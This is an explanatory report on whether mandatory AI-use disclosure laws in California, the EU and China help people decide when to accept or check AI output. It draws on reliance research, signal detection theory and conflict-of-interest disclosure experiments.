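# Do mandatory AI-use disclosure rules improve reliance decisions?

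## What do AI-use disclosure rules require, and what are they meant to improve?

AI-use disclosure rules are laws, court orders and professional rules that require someone to tell others when artificial intelligence was involved in a message, an image, a conversation or a piece of work. Most are recent. California, China and the European Union have such laws in force, and some courts have their own rules for lawyers. Supporters expect several benefits. One, which researchers can test, is that people who know AI was involved in something will use it better, trusting it when it is right and noticing when it is wrong.

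A reliance decision is the choice to accept, check or reject an AI system's output. Suppose a patient's clinic sends her a message, drafted by a language model from her test results, saying that her potassium level is normal and she should keep taking her blood-pressure tablets. If the model misread the result and she follows the message, she has overrelied on it. If the message is right and she stops the tablets because she doesn't trust a machine, she has underrelied, which may harm her just as much. A rule that made her less likely to accept any AI-drafted message, right or wrong, would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

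Checking can protect the patient from both errors, but it takes time. Scrutiny is the effort she puts into checking, and it shows in how long she looks at the message, whether she opens the laboratory report to compare the figures, whether she rings the clinic, and whether she finds the mistake. Feeling warier after reading a notice does not count as scrutiny if she does none of these things.

### Three kinds of statement

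The clinic might have to tell her that AI wrote the message, which is called a use disclosure. A use disclosure attached to a piece of content, such as the words "AI-generated" under a photograph, is called an AI label. She would learn from the disclosure where the message came from, but not whether the potassium figure is correct.

The clinic might instead have to give the patient a verification certificate, which is a signed statement that a human has checked the work. In this case, it would say that a named doctor has read the message and compared it with the laboratory report. A doctor could sign one even for a message written without AI. Some courts now ask lawyers for something similar. A third possibility is a risk warning, such as a line at the bottom of the message saying that automated messages sometimes contain mistakes.

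All of these are called "transparency", but they give the patient different information. The certificate is evidence about whether this message is right, provided the doctor really checked it. The warning describes what may go wrong with messages of this kind, though it seldom includes a number. The use disclosure does neither, so she has to rely on what she already believes about how well AI reads blood tests. Legislators have still mostly chosen use disclosures. Of the four laws below, one adds a risk warning and none requires a verification certificate.

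### California

California's AB 3030, in effect since 1 January 2025, fits the patient's case. The law, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. It does not cover appointment reminders or bills. Each communication must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay on display throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at both the start and end of an audio message. The instructions make the message easier to check, because a patient who doubts it knows whom to contact.

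Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The statute does not define "reviewed", so a nurse who only skims a draft may or may not satisfy it. The clinic also does not have to tell the patient that a review took place, so a message without a disclaimer could be one that a doctor wrote or one that a model wrote and a nurse approved. A message with the disclaimer is probably one that no clinician has read, since a clinic that had reviewed it could have left the disclaimer off. That is more useful to know than what the notice states, but only a patient who knows about the exemption can infer it. AB 3030 appears to remain as enacted, since Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* (2024), a copy of the codified section, lists no amendment after the original 2024 enactment.

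A second Californian law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user over time. The governor approved it in October 2025, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee has since listed its duties as existing law. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator must clearly notify users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always tell them they are talking to AI. In a long conversation, it must also by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Operators must also tell users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which is the only risk warning the four laws require.

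Much of SB 243 covers matters other than disclosure. Operators must maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content before their companion chatbots may talk to users, and from July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Act excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance, so it doesn't cover a bank's service bot that answers questions about mortgages. It also excludes many video-game characters and voice assistants.

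### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is much broader. It covers both providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on the sound, images, video and text their systems generate, so that software can detect where the material came from.

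Ordinary readers cannot see those marks. Deployers must add visible labels to two kinds of content. The first is deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would pass as authentic. The second is text that AI wrote or altered and that the deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Evidently artistic or satirical work needs only a lighter disclosure that does not spoil the work. Deployers must separately tell people when they use systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits.

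The duty to label text does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for its publication. Unlike California, the EU has explained what counts as a review. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe it as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone who knows the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking does not count, and neither does an editorial policy that exists only on paper. The exception is lost if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

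That standard is fairly demanding. A publisher who met it would have done what a verification certificate attests, but readers get no certificate. Under the Guidelines, the name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find, and a website's terms and conditions are an acceptable place for them. European readers are therefore in the same position as Californian patients. They can't tell whether an unlabelled article is human work or checked AI work, though a labelled one has probably had no competent check.

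Article 50 would do little for the patient herself. The European Commission treats text as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of people can read it. The labelling duty therefore excludes private correspondence, even when it is professional, and the Commission's examples include a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client on regulatory compliance. The chatbot duty requires a system to identify itself as AI only if it writes to the patient directly, so it does not apply when a clinician properly reviews the draft and sends it. The EU's visible labels therefore mostly don't cover one-to-one advice, even though patients and clients make some of their most important reliance decisions on it.

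Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment passed that summer gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Jarovsky (2026) reported the end of this grace period that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

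Companies can rely on a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by six independent experts and announced on 10 June 2026 in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). It covers the marks and the visible labels but not the chatbot notice. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), no single marking technique yet meets all the Act's requirements, so providers who sign must generally combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. They must also offer detection tools, generally for free. These tools would let readers check where a text or picture came from, but not whether it is true.

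In July, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged the Code adequate. By 18 November it had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Faegre Drinker points out that signing is not a safe harbour, because national authorities can still investigate what a signatory does.

### China

China's current labelling rules, the Measures, took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50 began to apply. AGORA's English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), sets out a two-layer scheme much like the European one. Explicit labels are words, sounds or symbols that users can plainly perceive. Implicit labels are stored in a file's metadata and record details such as the name or code of the service that made it. Companies that generate content must add implicit labels,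 and must also add explicit ones where an earlier regulation on "deep synthesis" requires them. Users who post AI-made material must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label.

The rules require platforms to tell viewers how sure they are that content is AI-generated, which neither the EU's nor California's rules provide for. If a platform finds an implicit label in a file, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the person posting declares AI use, it must say that the content might be AI-generated. If it has neither a label nor a declaration but detects traces of synthesis, it must say that the content is suspected of being AI-generated. These notices concern only the content's origin and don't indicate whether it is accurate.

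The Measures contain no exemption for text that a human has reviewed, so a Chinese label doesn't indicate that the text went unreviewed. But a service may supply a copy without the explicit label if a user asks for one and the user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labeling. The service must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among the companies that moved to comply. Zhipu's chatbot now shows an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to any text users copy from it. Caixin's online summary of the story, a set of bullet points, ends with "AI generated, for reference only". As is typical of such notices, this one identifies the summary's source but leaves readers to decide whether to believe it.

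### What the rules are for

Lawmakers most often say that these rules are meant to prevent deception. Recital 132 of the AI Act, one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles, refers to "specific risks of impersonation or deception" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 132*). The Commission's Guidelines add misinformation, manipulation and fraud. Caixin Global reports that the Chinese rules also target misinformation, although the Measures themselves open with broader aims such as the healthy development of AI and the public interest.

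A second purpose is to respect people's autonomy. In the European Commission's announcement of the Code, executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. On this view, people should have this information whether or not they use it.

Some disclosure rules are also meant to make clear who is responsible. The EU's exception for text depends on someone being responsible for the publication, and the European Commission wants AI agents, systems that book, buy or negotiate for someone, to disclose whom they are acting for. China's metadata lets officials trace a file to the service that made it. AB 3030 has no statement of purpose, but ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*, a law firm's note, lists accountability among the law's aims,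 along with transparency and informed decision-making. SB 243 is mainly about safety. An analysis of an earlier version for the California Legislature focused on addictive engagement and suicidal ideation, and the reminder to take a break after three hours is probably not meant to help a teenager judge whether the chatbot's advice is correct.

Disclosure rules are also meant to improve reliance, a purpose the European Commission states most clearly. It says the chatbot notice is meant to help people make informed decisions about a system's outputs, "to avoid overreliance on such systems", and to calibrate their trust. Its answers to common questions, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, repeat the point about trust. The Guidelines attribute this aim to Recital 132, but the recital mentions neither overreliance nor trust. It covers impersonation and deception, notice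 to people who are talking to a machine, and accessible formats for people with disabilities. The aim of better reliance is the Commission's interpretation of the law. The Commission names overreliance but addresses underreliance only by implication, when it refers to calibrated trust.

"Informed decisions" is also ambiguous. It can mean decisions that people make with the relevant facts in hand, which is a matter of autonomy, or decisions that turn out better because of those facts. Suppose the patient's message is wrong and carries the disclaimer that AB 3030 requires. She reads it, understands that a model wrote the message, and takes the tablets. Nobody has deceived her, the clinic has respected her right to know, and it is clear who sent the message, but her decision is no better than it would have been without the disclaimer. If the message had been right and the disclaimer had put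 her off taking the tablets, the rule would have served the same three purposes and left her worse off. Someone who values the right to know for its own sake can defend the law in both cases, whatever experiments on decisions show. The following sections test only whether people who receive these disclosures more often accept what is right and reject what is wrong.

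## When could knowing that AI was used lead to a better decision?

Knowing that AI was used improves a decision only if it leads the person to act differently in the right cases. Decision theorists measure this improvement as the value of information, which is the expected payoff of the best choice with the information minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an umbrella. Someone who leaves it at home on a wet day loses 100 points, someone who carries it on a dry day loses 50, and the other two outcomes lose nothing. If it rains on 20% of days, leaving the umbrella at home loses an average of 20 points a day and carrying it loses 40, so without a forecast it is better to leave it. A perfect forecast would reduce the loss to zero, so it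 is worth 20 points a day.

Now suppose the only information is whether the morning is cloudy. Half of mornings are, and rain follows 30% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. Carrying the umbrella is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above one in three, so a sensible person leaves it at home either way. Clouds are evidence of rain, but knowing about them doesn't improve this decision. A use disclosure can fail in the same way. The patient from the previous section may learn that a model drafted her message, rightly become a little less sure of it, and still have good reason to follow it.

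### A clerk who can check 40 filings

Suppose, for illustration, that a court receives 100 filings. Lawyers used AI for 40 of them, and 10% of those contain a false citation, compared with 2% of the other 60. That makes, on average, 4 bad filings in the first group and 1.2 in the second, or 5.2 in all. A clerk has time to check 40 filings and finds every false citation in the ones she checks. How many bad filings she finds depends on which lawyers disclose their AI use and how she responds to the disclosures.

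| Who discloses AI use | What the clerk checks | Bad filings caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 filings at random | 40 × 5.2% = 2.08 |
| All 40 AI users | The 40 disclosed filings | 40 × 10% = 4 |
| A random 20 of the AI users | The 20 disclosed filings, then 20 of the other 80 | 20 × 10% + 20 × 4% = 2.8 |
| The 20 most careful AI users | The 20 disclosed filings, then 20 of the other 80 | 20 × 2% + 20 × 6% = 1.6 |
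| The 20 most careful AI users | 40 of the 80 undisclosed filings | 40 × 6% = 2.4 |

If every AI user discloses, the clerk catches nearly twice as many bad filings without doing more work, because AI filings are five times as likely to be bad. If both groups had the same error rate, 5.2%, she would catch 2.08 bad filings on average, whichever filings she checked. If AI filings were less likely to be bad, the disclosures would still be useful, but she would need to check the filings prepared without AI instead.

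She therefore has to know which group is worse. If she believes that AI tools catch mistakes and spends all 40 checks on filings without a disclosure, she catches 0.8, less than half of what she would have caught at random. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain in general how this happens. Information can't hurt someone who uses it perfectly, since they can always ignore it. For everyone else, the benefit is the value the information adds to what they already know, minus a penalty for misusing it, and they are worse off when the penalty is larger. Their model concerns advice from an AI system, but the same calculation applies to a disclosure.

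One form of misuse that Guo and colleagues study is counting the same evidence twice. A clerk might move a filing up her pile because it reads like a chatbot's work, then move it up again when she sees the disclosure, although the disclosure only confirms what she already suspected. Even a clerk who avoided that mistake would gain little from the disclosure if she could already recognise AI-written filings. Guo and colleagues point out that a signal adds little when a person's decisions already reflect the information it contains.

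For disclosure to help, the clerk must also have time to check some filings, but not all of them. With no time she catches no bad filings, and with time to check all 100 she catches all 5.2, whether or not AI use is disclosed. In this example, disclosure helps most when she can check exactly as many filings as there are AI users, which lets her catch 1.92 more bad filings than she would without it.

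### When only some people disclose

If a random half of the AI users disclose, the gain over random checking falls from 1.92 to 0.72. The other 20 AI filings, which contain 2 false citations, are now grouped with the 60 that lawyers wrote without AI. This raises the error rate among filings without a disclosure from 2% to 4%, so the clerk can no longer treat them as fairly safe.

The people who disclose are unlikely to be a random half, though. Lawyers who obey a disclosure rule may also be the ones who check their citations, while careless lawyers, or those who fear losing credibility, may stay silent. Suppose 2% of the disclosed AI filings are bad, against 18% of the undisclosed ones. The error rate for AI filings as a whole is still 10%, so a clerk who relied on that figure would check the disclosed filings first. She would catch only 1.6 bad filings, fewer than she could expect from checking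 at random. Checking disclosed filings first beats random checking only if their own error rate is above the court's average of 5.2%, whatever the rate for AI filings in general.

A clerk who understood the pattern would treat disclosure as a sign of care and check only undisclosed filings. She would catch 2.4, only 0.32 more than with random checking, and that gain is a sixth of the gain from full disclosure. She would also have trouble discovering the pattern, since she can't see which of the undisclosed filings used AI. The simplest way would be to occasionally check a random sample from each pile and compare the error rates.

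A rule's exemptions can make disclosure a bad sign. California's AB 3030 exempts messages that a clinician has reviewed, so an AI disclosure on a message from a Californian clinic could mean that no clinician reviewed it, even though the same disclosure could be a good sign on a court filing.

The example also assumes that the filings stay the same, but a disclosure rule might change how many lawyers use AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this effect among creators on an online platform whose viewers mark down content labelled as AI-generated. Requiring disclosure is best only when AI content is valuable but not dominant and the cost savings are substantial but not overwhelming. When AI quality is low, the requirement mostly discourages AI use without making the content better. When AI quality is high, the viewers' markdown and the cost of enforcement discourage creators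 from using a tool that would have improved their work. The comparison is based on what creators produce, not on whether viewers' beliefs are accurate, but a court could face the same trade-off.

### Better judgment or just more caution?

The clerk only has to decide what to check, but most people who see an AI label have to accept or reject the item. Their overreliance rate is the share of incorrect items they accept, and their underreliance rate is the share of correct items they reject.

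Suppose a reader accepts 80% of true statements and 40% of false ones. After AI labels appear, she accepts 70% of the true ones and 29% of the false ones. Her overreliance rate has fallen by 11 points, which would look like a success if measured alone, but her underreliance rate has risen by 10 points.

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell true from false from their general willingness to accept. It assumes that each statement gives the reader an impression of how true it seems. True statements seem truer on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader accepts everything above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, use the standard formulas:

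d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)]/2

H is the share of true items the reader accepts, and FA ("false alarms") is the share of false items she accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means she accepts true and false items equally often. She leans towards accepting items when c is negative and towards rejecting them when it is positive.

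Before the labels, z(0.80) is 0.8416 and z(0.40) is −0.2533, so the reader's d′ is 1.09 and her c is −0.29. After the labels, z(0.70) is 0.5244 and z(0.29) is −0.5534, so her d′ is 1.08 and her c is 0.01. She has become more cautious but no better at telling true statements from false ones.

More caution can still help. If she reads 500 true and 500 false statements, she now wrongly rejects 50 more of the true ones and wrongly accepts 55 fewer of the false ones, so she makes about as many mistakes as before. If 900 are true and 100 are false, she rejects 90 more true statements to avoid accepting 11 false ones. That would be worthwhile only if believing a false statement did about eight times as much harm as rejecting a true one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general rule for the best cut-off, which depends on how common errors are and how much harm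 each kind of mistake does. Under this rule, overreliance means using a cut-off that is too lenient for the stakes, and "reflexive suspicion" means using one that is too strict. A notice that makes everyone warier would therefore help people who had been accepting too much and harm those who had been accepting too little.

Studies of misinformation show that sensitivity and bias can change separately. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed the available experiments on *Bad News*, an online game meant to teach players to recognise fake news. They found that, in all but two cases, players became more inclined to call news false without getting better at telling true news from false. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, a time limit lowered people's sensitivity from 1.44 to 1.17 but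 left their bias about the same.

An experiment therefore needs true items as well as false ones. Hubeny and colleagues ran one study with political headlines and another with statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Participants accepted similar shares of the false items, 28% of the headlines and 24% of the vaccine statements. But they accepted only 46% of the true headlines, compared with 66% of the true vaccine statements. If the studies had used only false items, the two groups would have looked about equally good at judging them.

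A use disclosure could raise d′ in two ways. If a reader sees both AI and human work, and the AI work is wrong more often, the label itself helps her tell which work is more likely to be wrong. The label could also prompt her to look something up. If a patient's clinic drafts every message with AI, the disclaimer can help her only in the second way, because it is the same whether the potassium figure in a message is right or wrong. Unless she checks, it can only make her more or less willing to accept all the messages.

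### Following the right advice

The same distinction matters when people weigh an AI system's advice against their own opinion. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's reliance level as how often that person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. The person can do worse than this ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss), or by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

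Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about ten X-rays, each of which either shows a fracture or doesn't, and the AI is right about six. An ideal doctor who could tell from the films when the AI was right would follow it on those six and get all ten right. A real doctor also follows it six times, but it is right on only four of those. She gets six X-rays right, the same as if she had always followed the AI. Her reliance level is perfect because she follows the AI as often as the ideal doctor does, so all four of her errors come from poor discrimination between its right and wrong answers.

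Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the harm came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, and a notice that only lowered their general trust in the AI would not have fixed that.

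A second re-analysis, of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, suggests that telling people how accurate the AI is might help more. People discriminated better when the researchers gave them this information than when a heatmap showed which words had influenced the AI. A disclosure only that AI was used doesn't include how often its advice is right.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure discrimination more directly. They ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and then let them change their answer. One score is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice. The other is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is incorrect. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether someone followed the AI or already agreed with it.

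Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found about ten that used Schemmer's approach and about ten that only compared the final decision with the advice. When someone who would have been wrong anyway accepts wrong advice, the simpler method counts it as overreliance and Schemmer's excludes it. The simpler method suits most use disclosures better because people usually have no earlier answer of their own, as when a patient opens a message about her potassium level.

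A higher score for "appropriate reliance" may not mean that people are better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not detectably depend on whether the advice was correct.

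### Why lower trust is not evidence of better reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. As Schemmer and colleagues explain, someone might follow a bank adviser's recommendation because it seems the best option, without trusting the adviser, or trust the adviser in general and reject a particular recommendation. People who report more trust tend to rely more, but reported trust only partly predicts reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a questionnaire on trust and reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how much participants agreed with an AI's advice.

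Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw which words had influenced it. Those who saw the words switched to correct advice in 38.9% of the relevant cases, compared with 29.6% for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The two groups resisted incorrect advice about equally often. Their average trust in the AI was almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a survey of trust alone would not have detected the apparent improvement in their decisions.

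People who say they trust a message less after learning that AI wrote it may still treat it as they would have before, reject more messages, whether accurate or not, or check messages and catch more mistakes. Their survey answers would be the same in each case, so researchers also need to know which messages were accurate and what people did with each one.

Lower trust can also make decisions worse. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Those averages imply that people were poor at telling good advice from bad (d′ of about 0.43) and strongly inclined to reject both (c of about 0.63). Yet when people and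 the AI disagreed, the AI was right more often, in roughly 21 of every 34 cases. Always accepting its answer would have made people right in those 21 cases, but their own choices made them right in between 17 and 18. A disclosure that made them warier of all the advice would have widened that gap.

How much trust is too much therefore depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. In one of the datasets, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time, little better than chance. They would have done better by taking its advice more often. In another, where people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Berger and colleagues found that a neutral willingness to take advice is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. People in this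 dataset were already close to neutral, so they had little to gain from trusting the AI more or less.

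## What happened when doctors and other advisers had to disclose conflicts of interest?

Disclosure rules are much older than generative AI, and many cover conflicts of interest, which arise when an adviser's own interests compete with the duty to give good advice. A doctor may recommend a drug made by a company that funds her research. Telling a patient about that funding is a little like telling him that AI drafted his doctor's message, since neither fact shows whether the advice is right. Researchers have spent two decades testing how people use this kind of information and how disclosing it affects advisers.

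### Jars of coins

Much of this research responds to an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results. In the experiment, 147 students played a guessing game about the value of six jars of coins. Some were "estimators", who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. Each estimator also received a written suggestion from an "adviser", who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

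In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and a note on the advice sheet explained this. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, up to $5.50 if it was over by more than $5. One of these groups had to disclose the conflict in large bold type just below the suggestion, and the other did not. Advisers also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, which let the researchers measure how far each adviser exaggerated.

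| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's payoff per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

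Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, a difference that could be due to chance, but advisers had raised their suggestions by $4. The estimators' guesses became less accurate and their payoffs fell by about a fifth, although this fall was only borderline statistically significant.

The experiment had a flaw, which Cain acknowledges. Most people undervalued the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted the inflated advice could end up with a less accurate guess. The average guess under disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, but individual guesses were further off than in the other groups.

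A second experiment, with 261 participants, avoided most of this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house, while advisers also had tax valuations and the prices of similar homes. Advisers copied out the disclosure by hand. Each pair stayed together for all four rounds, so advisers had a reputation to protect, and everyone learned some of the true prices during the experiment.

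Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated house prices by $31,351 when they did not disclose it and by $51,562 when they did. This time, estimators clearly discounted the advice more after disclosure, by about $14,000, but the suggestions were about $19,000 higher. Estimators' payoffs fell by more than a third, from $1.37 to $0.87 a house. Learning the true prices did not detectably help them, though they received only two rounds of feedback.

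A later direct replication of the house-price experiment again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflicts of interest. It found little or no evidence that estimators guessed higher, became less accurate or discounted the advice more. However, when the results of both experiments were combined, estimators earned less with disclosure. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the effect on the people they advise.

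### Why advisers exaggerated and people still listened

Cain and his co-authors propose two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is moral licensing, or feeling freer to behave badly after doing something good. An adviser who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone may decide that a person who has been warned can look after herself. The other is strategic exaggeration. An adviser who expects the estimator to subtract a few dollars may add a few first, which Cain compares to yelling at people who have covered their ears. Both would produce the same inflated suggestion, so the coin experiment cannot distinguish between them. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both in further experiments and describe each as a way that disclosure can make advice worse.

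Estimators had a different difficulty, which psychologists call anchoring. People tend to stay close to a number even when they know it is unreliable. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions on topics such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that the person wanted them to answer too low. A third group read that the suggestion was random, and a fourth read a vague statement that its source "may have been trying" to sway them one way or another. Answers followed the suggestions, and none of the four warnings made a detectable difference, including the two that told students which way the source wanted to sway them.

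Cain and colleagues found one remedy, which was to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side. Unlike disclosure alone, this gives people something to compare the biased number with.

People may also follow advice they distrust because refusing is uncomfortable. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and made half of them advisers. Each of the others chose between two die-roll lotteries, A and B, with small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. A was plainly better, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. Choosers could read both lists of prizes and decided while the adviser watched.

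When advisers did not disclose their conflict of interest, 42% of choosers took B, the worse prize, compared with 76% when advisers had to disclose it in writing. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended B, 53% followed the advice without disclosure and 81% with it, so different recommendations could explain only some of the gap. Choosers who read the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Someone who measured only trust might have concluded that disclosure had protected them, even though it made them more likely to take the worse prize.

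Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a request for a favour. In their other experiments, the pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, describe the worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will signal distrust. For example, if a doctor tells a patient that he earns a fee for everyone he enrols in a drug trial, her refusal to join may look like an accusation rather than ordinary caution.

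### When disclosure improved the advice

Estimators in the coin and house experiments could not punish an adviser or earn money by skipping the task. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, changed both conditions. They gave each "investor" 100 points to keep or stake on predicting a hidden number between 1 and 100. A prediction within 10 of the number doubled the stake, and any other prediction halved it. The adviser knew the number lay between 26 and 50, so an honest suggestion was 38. Advisers earned more when the investor's prediction was higher, but only if the investor staked something. In some groups, the investor could also give up 10 points to fine an adviser 25 points for bad advice.

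| | Average bias in the advice | Average error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no fines | 20 | 22 |
| No disclosure, fines available | 20 | 23 |
| Disclosure, no fines | 15 | 22 |
| Disclosure, fines available | 10 | 14 |

Disclosure alone did not make the advice more biased here, perhaps because suspicious investors could choose not to invest. With no fines available, 22% of investors who knew about the conflict staked nothing, compared with none of those who did not know. Disclosure and fines together halved the bias. The threat of a fine seems to have been enough, since only 15% of investors in that group chose to fine a bad adviser.

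Investors' predictions improved because the advice improved, not because they became better judges of it. In the group with disclosure and fines, they moved an average of only 3 points away from the suggestion, which Church and Kuang call woefully inadequate.

Some advisers can also avoid the conflict altogether, as a doctor can by refusing a drug company's gifts. The first experiment in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) gave advisers no such choice. Advisees saw nine squares of a grid of 900 dots and estimated how many dots in the whole grid were filled in. Advisers, who knew the answer, earned more if the estimate was too high. Disclosure again backfired. On average, advice was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it, and advisees' estimates went from 14 too high to 100 too high. Disclosure also lowered advisees' trust in the advice from 3.48 to 2.98 on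 a five-point scale.

In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for an accurate estimate or paid more for an inflated one. Without disclosure, 63% chose the higher payment, and with it a conflict of interest. When they would have to disclose the conflict, 33% chose it, and most of those who declined gave ethical reasons. Average bias in the advice fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees who got within 10 dots of the answer rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, mandatory disclosure reduced the number of advisers accepting a conflict by a similar amount. The number also fell when disclosure was voluntary but advisees would learn that an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

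With disclosure, these advisees trusted advisers without a conflict more than those with one, a difference that did not appear when nobody disclosed. But their estimates did not reflect this difference in trust. Advisers who disclosed a conflict gave advice that was 52 dots too high on average, and the advisees who received it guessed 65 dots too high.

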